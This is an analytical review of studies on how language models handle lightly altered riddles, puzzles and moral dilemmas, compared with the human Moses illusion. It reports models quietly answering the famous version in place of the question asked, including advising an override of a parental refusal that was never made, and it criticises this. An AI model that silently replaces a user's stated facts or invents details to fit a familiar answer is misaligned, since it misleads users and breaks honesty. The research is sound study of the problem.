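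Substitution also departs from what the asker stipulated. People who raise organ rejection are usually making a hard case easier, while a model that treats the five dead people as alive makes an easy case harder. In Alexander's example, the asker changed the case and said so. That would weaken a defense of substitution based on Alexander's technique, which encourages people to face the hard question instead of settling for the easy one. A respondent who finds the altered trolley problem too easy can answer it first and then openly change the case by asking what would follow if the five were alive.

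Alexander's reason for the rule doesn't apply very well here, because nobody escapes an uncomfortable conclusion by imagining five more people in danger. A more basic reason to accept stipulations is that they determine which case people are discussing. If each person may quietly replace the facts, two people can disagree about the answer without having considered the same question.

It is sometimes right to resist a stipulation. Foot points out that in real life the man on the other track would hardly ever be certain to die, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. She also mentions Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy not long before rescuers arrived. Someone who gets used to accepting that there are only two options may stop looking for a third, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. Foot sets the uncertainty aside because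 she is interested in abortion and thinks medical outcomes are sometimes certain. Whether to accept a stipulation therefore depends partly on whether it holds in the situations the argument is meant to cover.

Another version of the LessWrong entry recommends a compromise. If the imagined world is all but impossible, you can accept that the argument is valid but dispute whether it applies to the real world. This is reasonable, but it requires you to say what you are doing, so in Grice's terms it is closer to opting out than to a quiet violation. The case for resisting hypotheticals therefore doesn't help to justify substitution, in which the respondent changes the facts without telling anyone. The change to the trolley problem also gives no new reason to resist it, since a trolley heading for dead bodies is no less realistic than one heading for living people.

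### Three people who might be asking

The force of the triviality objection depends on who is asking. It has little force if the asker is a philosophy student who has written "five dead people". Ethics students learn to compare cases that differ in one respect, and they know that an easy case can be informative. This student may want to see which arguments still hold when the five no longer need saving. The usual debate would be a poor answer because it assumes that the five are alive. The student could also make a much subtler change. If they described Foot's driver and the model discussed Thomson's bystander, the model would miss a distinction that the student may have to explain in an essay.

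The objection doesn't apply to someone writing a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. In cpldcpu's collection, some questions are easy by design. One is a version of the puzzle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. One of the doors is unlocked and has a large exit sign above it, and the prompt says that you may ask a question "or just leave". A model that decides this is too easy to be the real question has made the mistake that the prompt was written to detect.

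The objection is strongest for a user who half remembers the puzzle. There are probably many such users, because the trolley problem has spread well beyond philosophy departments. Edmonds (2025) says in *Thought experiment 10* that it has become "a runaway meme". Someone who knows it mainly from jokes, and has forgotten what made it difficult, might write that a trolley is heading for five people and that a lever would send it down another track, then ask whether you would pull the lever. They have left out the person on the other track, so the answer is obviously yes. The question contains no surprising word to support the relevance argument, and people often forget part of a story. The easiness of the question is therefore good evidence that the user meant to ask a harder one.

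It is much weaker evidence when the user has written "five dead people". Someone who vaguely recalls that five people end up dead could conceivably write that, but would be unlikely to then call the other person "living".

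## Whether people forgive a wrong word or fail to notice it

Psychologists argued about a similar mistake in people long before anyone tried altered riddles on language models. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the biblical story is about Noah. They may notice the wrong name and politely answer the question the speaker meant, or they may not notice it. Defenders of substitution can use this comparison to say that models do what considerate people do, but only if people notice the error and forgive it.

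### The Moses illusion

Erickson and Mattson (1981) were the first to study this mistake, now called the Moses illusion. They showed people general-knowledge questions one at a time, four of them with a wrong name, and warned that some questions might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people gave the ordinary answer to the faulty questions 52.3% of the time, despite knowing the right name. An article in The Conversation reports a higher rate for the ark question, with 80% of participants missing the error even though they had also seen an example of a faulty question.

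In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson asked people to judge statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. People judging a statement aren't trying to answer a question helpfully, so politeness might explain some of the difference. But they are also checking the statement's accuracy, which should make a wrong name easier to notice.

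Later studies confirmed that people often make this mistake even when they know the right answer. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes one in which Duke undergraduates who could later supply the correct fact had still missed 41% of such errors. It calls these lapses "knowledge neglect".

### The cooperative explanation

The cooperative explanation applies the charitable defence to people. On this account, people assume, as Grice said they would, that the speaker has asked a question they can answer. The speaker evidently wants a number, and the rest of the sentence makes clear which story they mean. So "Two" is the helpful reply, and objecting to the name would be pedantic.

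Song and Schwarz found in *The Moses illusion* (2008) that people made the mistake less often when the print was hard to read. In a 2015 study, a fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion, had a similar effect. Suspicious people may be less willing to overlook a wrong word, but they may also read more carefully, so these findings fit either explanation, that people usually forgive the word or that they fail to notice it.

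### What Reder and Kusbit ruled out

In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tried to separate the possible causes. They told some participants to answer literally, so the correct response to the Moses question was "can't say". They told others to overlook small errors and answer the gist, so the correct response was "two". If people normally notice the wrong name and ignore it, the literal task should be easier, because they only have to report what they noticed. But participants found the gist task easier. *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner's 2002 doctoral thesis, tabulates the early experiments and lists the gist group's accuracy as 75.6%. The literal group's accuracy was 61.7% for questions with few terms related to the answer and 42.1% for questions with many.

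Speckmann and Unkelbach object that the gist task may have been easier only because it matches the low-effort way people usually read. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between the two groups. But the literal group also gave the ordinary answer to about a third of the faulty questions, which is hard to explain as politeness when the experimenters had asked them to report errors. A defender of the politeness explanation would have to say that these participants forgot the instruction or chose to disregard it.

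Another possibility was that people had skipped the wrong name. Reder and Kusbit tested this by showing the questions one word at a time and letting participants control the pace. If participants missed the error because they skipped the name, they should have spent less time on it than when they caught the error. They spent, if anything, longer, so they had read it. The extra time doesn't by itself show that they paused to forgive the mistake, because according to Büttner's summary, people read words in general more slowly on the questions they got wrong.

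Reder and Kusbit also considered whether people had trouble recalling the relevant fact. They had some participants study the facts beforehand, which made their answers faster and more accurate but hardly affected the illusion. In two experiments combined, the illusion occurred on 31% of the faulty questions whose facts people had studied and 35% of the others.

Reder and Kusbit eliminated three explanations and were left with partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept a close enough fit. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, argue that memory has to work this way, since people rarely phrase a question exactly as someone else stored the fact. Because Reder and Kusbit reached partial matching by elimination, their case for it depends on there being no other explanation. Their case against forgiveness is more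 direct, because it rests on what people did when told not to forgive wrong words.

Kamas and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers measure improvement. When participants studied sentences with "NOAH" in capitals, they later missed 24% of the errors, compared with 29% when nothing was in capitals. But they also said "can't say" more often to questions that had nothing wrong with them. A measure that accounts for both kinds of answer showed no reliable improvement in telling faulty questions from sound ones, so the capitals had apparently only made people more willing to object.

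### Paying people to notice

Speckmann and Unkelbach made it easier to report an error and more costly to ignore one. They ran four experiments with 914 people in total, using 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. For the ark question, the options were "two", "three", a statement that the question had no answer, and "don't know". Because the correct option was always listed, people could point out a mistake without interrupting the experimenter or seeming rude. In the first experiment, they still gave the ordinary answer to 49% of the faulty questions.

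In the second experiment, the researchers checked afterwards whether each person knew the relevant name or fact. The illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52% when they left out the questions for which people lacked that knowledge.

The last two experiments, with just over 600 students, introduced payment. One group gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, another gained or lost 15 cents, and a third received no payment for accuracy. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. The table combines the two experiments and shows how each group answered the faulty questions.

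| Gain or loss per answer | Ordinary answer, such as "two" | Said it had no answer | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% | 9% |
| 15 cents | 41% | 45% | 11% |
| 30 cents | 39% | 46% | 12% |

About 87% of the illusion therefore remained at the higher rate of pay. People did not reliably identify more errors, and most of the small improvement came from their choosing "don't know" more often. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid about four euros for each ordinary answer they prevented.

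Speckmann and Unkelbach meant the payments to test whether people were making too little effort, but the payments also test whether people were being polite. A student who noticed "Moses" and chose "two" anyway would have given up 30 cents for the correct answer and lost another 30 for the wrong one. A few students might do that, but it is a poor explanation for 39% of the answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach mention that people tend to avoid options like "none of the above", which might account for some of the errors, but the students chose the equivalent option for nearly half of the faulty questions.

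The payments were small, so larger ones might have worked better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes to more than a month's income on other tasks that tend to produce biased answers. People took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved slightly or not at all. They evidently tried harder, so lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main cause of such errors.

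### Reading well enough for the task

Partial matching fits a broader theory of language comprehension. Ferreira and Patson argue in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (2007) that readers form a representation of a sentence that is just good enough for their task and need not be complete or accurate. Ferreira and two colleagues had made the case in *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002), partly from sentences that mislead readers at first. For example, a reader of "While Anna dressed the baby played" may initially think that Anna dressed the baby. Ferreira and her colleagues found that such misreadings can persist even after people have worked out the correct grammar.

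On this account, whether a representation is "good enough" depends on what the reader has to do, and answering the ark question requires only enough detail to find the number. A reader can stop there without considering the speaker at all, whereas charity depends on what the speaker meant.

The theory also helps explain why the wrong word has to be close in meaning to the right one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God, and both their stories involve water. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. In a 1990 Dutch study that Büttner lists, people missed 29% of the errors when the two names were closely related and 16% when they were not.

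However, this doesn't show that people fail to notice the closer words. A forgiving reader would also treat Moses and Nixon differently, because someone might say "Moses" for "Noah" by accident but would hardly say "Nixon". The noisy-channel account of how readers repair garbled sentences makes the same prediction. We therefore need the results on instructions and payments to tell the two explanations apart.

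People are probably more likely to misread an altered dilemma when the changed word is close in meaning to the original. Opposites count as close because they describe the same feature of a thing. One of Speckmann and Unkelbach's faulty questions asks in what year Germany won the Second World War, and people are prone to answer 1945. A reader could miss "dead" in an altered trolley problem in the same way, even though the famous version assumes the opposite.

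How well a word fits the scene seems to matter too. Büttner lists experiments from 1993 in which Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. In one, 60% noticed the problem when the question included the word "survivors", but only 17.5% did when the word was "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", which only implies that the people are alive. Only 23% noticed the problem in another question, about "the surviving dead". "Dead" fits a question about burial so well that most people missed the contradiction. It also fits a story about a fatal trolley, which may be another reason people overlook it there.

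### Changed premises in reasoning problems

The ark question is about a fact, whereas a dilemma has premises that determine the answer. In *The role of language comprehension in reasoning*, Mata, Schubert and Ferreira (2014) studied a closer parallel, using problems in which intuition suggests one answer and careful thought another. In the best-known of these problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Ten cents would be correct if the bat cost $1, so some of these people may have reasoned well from a premise they had misread.

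Mata and colleagues tested whether wrong answers to such problems come from poor reasoning or from misrepresenting a premise. In four studies, they had people solve problems, then showed them the problems again and checked whether they noticed changes. They attribute at least some of the bias to good-enough representations of the premises. Their method avoids the question of politeness, because people asked whether a text has changed have no reason to deliberately ignore a change.

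This task closely resembles an altered dilemma because people see a changed version of a problem they already know, and the change may affect the answer. But these participants had just solved the original problem, while most people who read an altered trolley problem last saw the famous version long ago. They also know the famous version as a story with a standard debate, which may give them stronger expectations about what the text will contain.

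### People who half notice

More recent work suggests that noticing is a matter of degree. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 people to answer similar questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then to answer again without a time limit. People correctly rejected 20.4% of the faulty questions in the first round and 35.9% in the second. Their average confidence in the first round was 72.1% when they answered a faulty question wrongly, compared with 90.3% when they answered a sound one correctly.

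So the wrong word often affected people who gave the ordinary answer. This complicates the distinction between reinterpretation and a missed change, since a word can lower a person's confidence without changing their answer. But lower confidence is not evidence of forgiveness, because a person who had worked out that the speaker meant Noah would have little reason to doubt that the speaker wanted the answer "two". People may have been less confident just because "Moses" fitted their memory less well. They were also more confident in their wrong answers to the questions that misled the most people, as we would expect if the wrong words in those questions fitted better.

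Beucler and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen faulty questions do worse when they later have to supply the correct facts (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010, *Memory and the Moses illusion*). This is easier to explain if people missed the error than if they silently corrected it, because correcting it would have brought the right name to mind.

### Using the same tests on models

To help tell whether people forgive an error or fail to notice it, researchers can instruct them to answer literally, reward them for accuracy, or check what they took in. Instructions and rewards are most informative when they don't change people's answers. If someone keeps giving the ordinary answer after being told to report errors, or when it costs them money, forgiveness is an unlikely explanation. If they stop, they may have been forgiving the error before, or the instruction or reward may have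 made them read more carefully.

Each test needs some adjustment for a language model. A model can follow an instruction to read literally, but it has no use for 30 cents, so a tester would need another way to penalize wrong answers. Checks of whether it registered a word are harder to interpret. A model processes every word of a prompt, so it cannot skip one as a hurried reader might, but the word may have little influence on its answer. If the tester then asks whether the five people were alive, the model can usually consult the prompt again. A correct reply would show that it can use the word, but not that it used the word in its first answer.

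The human results also can't explain why a model makes the same mistake. People may accept a partial match because their attention and memory are limited, and studies have found that they fall for the illusion more often when they have to remember something else at the same time. A model might give the famous answer because that answer so often follows similar wording in its training data. Or it might notice the change and decide that the asker made a mistake, which people in these experiments apparently seldom did. People's answers about Moses therefore can't serve defenders of substitution as an example of charity, or their opponents as proof that models never show it.

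Answering "two" to the Moses question is also easier to defend than giving the famous answer to an altered dilemma. Moses took no animals onto the ark, so outside an experiment the speaker almost certainly meant Noah, and "two" tells them what they wanted to know. The trolley problem with five people who are already dead has its own answer, so a reader who gives the famous one may not be answering the question that was asked.

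## What models do with altered riddles and dilemmas

A model that gives the famous answer to an altered dilemma may have inferred that the asker meant the famous version, or the change may never have affected its answer. Most studies of altered riddles measure how often models answer incorrectly but don't directly test which of these happened. Some still offer useful evidence, especially those that record a model's reasoning or vary how familiar the wording is.

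### Overriding a refusal that nobody made

The medical cases are the most worrying in practice. When Mount Sinai researchers told models that a child's parents had agreed to a blood transfusion, many still advised overriding a refusal the parents had never made. The researchers drew on Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which contrasts quick intuition with slower reasoning. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, says that a model may default to the most familiar answer even when that answer "overlooks critical details", which would mean that the models missed the change.

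The advice alone doesn't prove that the model overlooked the consent, because a model that noticed it and took it for a mistake could have given the same advice. But that would be a strange mistake for an asker to make. "Consented" is not a typo for "refused", and anyone who remembers the textbook case will remember that the parents refused, since that is what makes it a dilemma. The doctors can give the blood if the parents have agreed, but may need to go to court if they have refused, so a model that suspected an error would have had good reason to mention it.

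### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked at whole solutions as well as final answers. They collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and edited each as lightly as they could to make the answer obvious. In one famous puzzle, for example, the task is to find one counterfeit coin among twelve with three weighings. In the altered version, all twelve are counterfeit, and the task is to identify the counterfeit ones.

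All ten models tested did worse on the easy versions. The table shows six of them. The second-to-last column gives the number of altered puzzles, out of 97, for which the model's solution wrongly reused material from the famous version. The last column gives the number of those solutions that were nearly identical to the famous solution and reached a wrong answer.

| Model | Famous puzzles correct | Altered puzzles correct | Solutions with carried-over material | Near-copies of the famous solution |
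|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 | 14 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 | 20 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | Not counted | Not counted |

These scores don't show how often models fail on altered puzzles in general, because Malek and colleagues told the puzzle writers to check that large models still got the puzzles wrong, and to try again if the models solved them.

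The paper itself contains a slip. It says the models performed "significantly better on the unpuzzles", its name for the altered versions, but its table shows that they did worse on them. The extra "un" reverses the meaning, and readers can safely correct it because the table and the rest of the paper make the intended meaning clear. An altered puzzle sent on its own rarely comes with evidence like that.

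The carried-over material counts against the charitable defence. Someone who decided that the asker meant the famous puzzle would solve that puzzle. Malek and colleagues examined solutions from eight models for carried-over material and found it in 447, but only 214 of these, slightly under half, were near-copies of the famous solution. The others mixed material from the famous version with something else. The near-copies could be reinterpretations, though some didn't acknowledge that the question was different.

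### Solutions that fit neither puzzle

A person could easily make the edit in the altered chameleon puzzle by accident. In the famous version, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. Adding two changes a count's remainder on division by 3 in the same way as subtracting one, so each meeting shifts all three remainders equally. Two counts that start with different remainders will therefore always have different remainders. If every chameleon ended up the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so those two must have started with the same remainder. The remainders of 13, 15 and 17 are 1, 0 and 2, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

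The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The 15 purple and 15 yellow ones can now meet in pairs and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes.

OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it didn't mention this simple solution. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones, and showed that this total always leaves the same remainder when divided by 3. The total starts at 45, which leaves no remainder. There would be a remainder if all 47 chameleons were purple or all were yellow, but not if all were maroon, so o1 concluded that they can all turn maroon. Its argument rules out the other two colours, but it doesn't show that the chameleons can all reach maroon.

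If o1 had interpreted the asker as meaning 13, it would have calculated with 13 and answered no. It calculated with 15, so the changed number affected its answer, and o1 didn't miss the change either. It seems to have read the numbers literally and then used the method from the famous version, which is hard to describe as a deliberate choice between two readings.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also calculated with 15, but it got the remainder of 47 wrong and answered no. Its written solution suggests that it was trying to solve the altered version, although the familiar answer may have made the arithmetic mistake harder to notice. A tester who saw only the final answer would probably conclude that the model had answered the famous version.

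Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a stranger mix of answers to a river-crossing puzzle. In the famous version, four people and their supplies have to cross in a boat that holds 100 kg. In the altered version, the boat holds 300 kg. Claude worked out that the whole load weighs 290 kg and is within the limit, but then said that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg". It planned five crossings, including one by two people with a combined weight of 170 kg. The plan is unnecessary for the larger boat and impossible for the smaller one, so it wouldn't help the asker on either reading.

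In another case, o1 invented a fact to fit the odd word to the famous answer. The original riddle, about a line of ducks, has the answer three. The altered version puts two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so the answer is five. o1 answered three and explained that the chicken was really one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken". This is closer to reinterpretation than anything in the chameleon solution. But o1 didn't suggest that the asker had made a slip, and nobody who wanted the duck riddle would write "the chicken" three times by accident.

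On an altered version of the Linda problem, which comes from research by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, o1 came close to giving a flagged answer. In the original, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and the reader must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is correct, because adding a condition can't make something more likely. In the altered version, the description includes the fact that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the second option is only that she is active in it, so that option is certain. o1 identified the question as a version of a well-known problem, listed the options in their "classic form", and chose the bank teller. A careful user could find the difference by comparing the two lists, but o1 didn't point it out and presented its choice as the answer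 to the user's own question.

The charitable defence is stronger for a puzzle about socks. A man in the dark has socks in three colours. The famous version asks how many he must take out to be sure of a black pair, and the answer is 40. The altered version asks how many he needs "to have one sock for each foot", and the official answer is two. o1 answered four, which guarantees a matching pair. Malek and colleagues think it copied this from a different sock puzzle, and they may be right. But people getting dressed usually want their socks to match, and o1's response was explicitly about finding a matching pair, so its answer may suit the asker's purpose better than the official one.

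### The same puzzle in a new setting

Malek and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow the logic of the altered puzzles at all. They took 64 altered puzzles with simple answers and had models rewrite each one in a different setting. In one rewrite, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both start supporting the third.

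All nine models in this test did better on the reworded puzzles than on the altered ones. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. So the models often had the ability to solve the altered puzzles, but the resemblance to a famous text seems to have hindered them.

The selection of puzzles probably exaggerates the effect. The writers kept altered puzzles that large models got wrong, and kept reworded ones only if the model that reworded them got them right. There may have been little to explain for o3, since it scored slightly lower on the famous versions of the same 64 puzzles (73%) than on the altered ones.

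A defender of substitution can accept this result. Rewording a puzzle makes it less likely to trigger a memory of the original, but it also removes any reason to suspect a slip, since nobody writes "Chelsea fans" when they mean "chameleons". A model that was charitably correcting slips would therefore also do better on the reworded puzzles. The test shows that the models could do the reasoning, but not whether they had noticed the change.

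### Riddles with the trick removed

To compare models with people, Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer was correct. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. In another original, you must choose between a room on fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion is the safe choice because it must have starved. The altered version replaces the fire with an empty room and the three years with three days, so the empty room is safe and the famous answer, the lion, is wrong.

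Each of nine models answered every riddle ten times. On average, they answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly. The researchers also recruited 100 people through Princeton University, who each answered six of the riddles on paper with no time limit. These people did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% correct, than on the genuine ones, with 50.5% correct. The people looked for a trick in 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

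To check whether the models had memorised the genuine riddles, the researchers then gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. All nine models could finish the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth" almost word for word, while no model could finish some of the others. Each standard deviation increase in a model's recall of a riddle went with 43% higher odds of solving the genuine version and 24% lower odds of solving the altered one.

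| Respondent | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | Not tested |

In the first two rows, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered equally many riddles and solved nearly all the genuine ones, but Gemini was right about the altered ones far more often. Remembering a famous text well therefore doesn't force a model to give the famous answer. The scores could reflect a difference in how reliably the two models detect a changed detail, or in how readily they treat it as the asker's mistake.

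### How a defender could answer these results

Missed changes and reinterpretation would both explain the link with memory. The better known a riddle is, the more people will want to ask it, and the more sense it makes to suspect that an odd version is a mistake. A model has no direct record of how often people ask each riddle, so how well it remembers the text may be the best evidence it has.

The comparison with people is also less damaging than it looks. The researchers left out eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle, which is sensible in a study of reasoning, but it means that, as far as possible, the remaining participants had no famous answer to give. A better comparison would use people who know the riddles well. They might do much worse than 80.5%, since in experiments on the Moses illusion, people who knew the story of the ark often missed the wrong name.

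The wording of some altered riddles also suggests a trick. "How is this possible?" implies that something seems impossible, but there is nothing surprising about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A reader who assumes that the asker is cooperating therefore has a good Gricean reason to look for a hidden difficulty. However, only nine of the 30 riddles ask how something is possible. Another ten end with a question such as "What am I?", which is typical of riddles but doesn't suggest that anything is impossible.

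Even when a question invites a trick answer, that doesn't excuse ignoring the changed detail, because a respondent can look for a trick that fits everything the asker wrote. The researchers also accepted trick answers that fitted the altered text. For example, they would count a model as correct if it said that the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday.

A stronger objection is that the researchers asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. If a model gave more than one answer, they marked the response wrong or excluded it as ambiguous. A model that answered the altered riddle and then added the answer to the famous one, in case the asker had meant that, would get no credit. The study therefore doesn't show how often models would reply this way if they were free to. But a model could still include a few words such as "assuming you meant Sunday" in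 its explanation. The researchers have released their data, so someone could search the explanations for such remarks.

With extended reasoning switched off, the models also had little opportunity to consider what the asker meant. That may explain their errors, but it makes it less likely that the errors came from weighing the two readings and choosing the more charitable one.

### What happens when models reason first

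Models that reason at length before answering tend to do better. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variations of 25 well-known puzzles. The reasoning model o3 solved 89 of them, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length first, solved 44. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

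They also gave five small open models stricter instructions, such as not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best of the five, a Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. If most of the errors had come from models filling in what the asker left out, a ban on assumptions should have prevented more of them. But none of the instructions said that the puzzle's wording was correct, and small models often make mistakes unrelated to a puzzle's famous version.

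Written reasoning is also the best evidence that models sometimes do reinterpret problems. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems and read models' reasoning about them. One puzzle resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, but its text included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A model took this statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

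Another puzzle resembled Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each new pair takes time to mature and the population grows according to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair was permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model labelled this reading "trivial", treated the infertility as temporary, and computed the Fibonacci sequence. This is an example of the triviality objection, because the model rejected the question as written for being too easy.

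In both cases the model noticed the detail and decided that the asker had meant something else. The defence is right that models sometimes reinterpret questions, but these are poor examples of charitable reading. Someone who wanted the Tower of Hanoi would have no reason to mention what the problem was not, and "permanently" is an unlikely slip for "temporarily". A considerate reader who suspected a mistake would at least say so.

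Jang and colleagues also tried to measure how often models understand a condition and still get the answer wrong. They had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt's reasoning and judge whether they reflected the conditions in the question. They calculated accuracy only for the attempts that passed this check. The table compares the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size but doesn't reason at length. The problems came from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and were altered by adding conditions that change the answer.

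| Model | Attempts that reflected the conditions | Correct answers among those attempts | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.6% | 59.1% | 45.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 81.8% | 49.2% | 42.5% |

The reasoning model identified the conditions slightly more often but was less likely to reach the right answer when it did. The accuracy figures have margins of error of around seven points, so the difference might be due to chance. If it is real, many of the reasoning model's errors came after it had identified the change. Those errors need not be reinterpretations, because a model can interpret a hard problem correctly and then make an ordinary mistake or fall back on a familiar method.

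Jang and colleagues found signs of such drift. They checked whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. If a model had inferred at the start that the asker meant the original problem, its reasoning should have stayed close to the original solution throughout. A gradual increase looks more like reasoning that begins with the question as given and slips into a familiar solution.

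The paper describes the models' behaviour in one place as "deliberate overrides" of the user's instructions, but says elsewhere that a model "unconsciously edits" the conditions. Each description may fit different answers. The model that blamed a typing error made something like a decision, while a model that drifts into the wrong method may never have considered what the asker meant.

### Mammoths in December

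A charitable explanation of a model's answer can be tested on questions unrelated to famous riddles. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on LessWrong, reports that GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked to say in one word whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Most people would take "December" to mean last December and say no. A defender might say that because the asker obviously knows mammoths are extinct, the model looked for a more sensible question, such as whether mammoths ever lived through a December.

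If the model said yes out of generosity towards the asker, it should be equally generous about other extinct animals. The older GPT-4 also said yes about mammoths, but it said no about Steller's sea cows, steppe bison, Neanderthals and mainland mammoths. Generosity can't explain this pattern, because a question about sea cows is just as odd. A more likely reason is that the last mammoths survived on an Arctic island for thousands of years after the others died out, and many news articles reported that they had lived longer than people thought. These models are old, but we could test any model's generosity the same way, with a question that deserves as much generosity but has no familiar answer.

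The post includes some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about the mammoths. The reasoning covers what the user might mean and whether the question was a trick, then concludes with great confidence that the user wanted to know whether mammoths had lived through Decembers in general. It never considers last December. So a model can reason about the asker's intention and still miss the reading that most people would choose first.

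Some readers of the post blamed the demand for a one-word answer, which makes it hard to ask what the user means. But GPT-5 sometimes replied "Unclear" or "Year?", so a strict format doesn't always prevent a model from pointing out a problem.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those in these studies, and the failure rates may have changed a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the altered riddles, so the problem was already far from universal. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested a newer generation, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on puzzles written by people. Of the 75 riddles that all the models attempted, 72 were solved by at least one model. These were ordinary riddles, so the result doesn't show how the same models would handle altered ones. The older models that Fascendini and colleagues tested were also good at genuine riddles, but most of those models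 got about half or more of the altered ones wrong.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would independently vary how famous the original is and how much the edit looks like a mistake. The main difficulty is that small edits are usually both easier to make by accident and easier to miss. If models gave the famous answer more often after a one-digit change than after an added word, they might have taken the digit change for a mistake or failed to notice it.

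We can avoid this by comparing edits of the same size. Suppose we keep the 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons but change the 13 purple ones to 14 in some trials and to 18 in others. Both changes replace one digit and turn the answer from "no" to "yes", and the solutions are equally long. With 14, a yellow and a maroon chameleon can meet, leaving 16 purple and 16 maroon, which can then pair off and turn yellow. With 18, a purple and a maroon chameleon can meet, leaving 17 purple and 17 yellow, which can then pair off and turn maroon. But 14 is a more likely typo for 13, because 4 is next to 3 in the top row of a keyboard and 8 is not. A model that corrects typos should therefore answer "no" more often for 14 than for 18, while a model that misses the change should answer "no" equally often for both.

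The tester could also leave the edit unchanged and misspell a few unrelated words elsewhere in the message. People suspect more slips when the surrounding text contains errors. If the model is also treating the edit as a slip, the misspellings should make it answer the famous version more often. If it is failing to detect the edit, they should make no difference, or even help it detect the edit by making the text look less like the famous version.

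The tester would need altered versions of both well-known and obscure puzzles of similar difficulty to vary fame. Fascendini and colleagues' test of whether a model can continue a text from memory would show which puzzles that model knows well. Varying fame alone wouldn't separate the explanations, because both predict that models will give the original's answer more often when the original is well known. But fame should matter most for edits that could easily be slips if models reinterpret the puzzle, and about equally for likely and unlikely slips if they miss the change.

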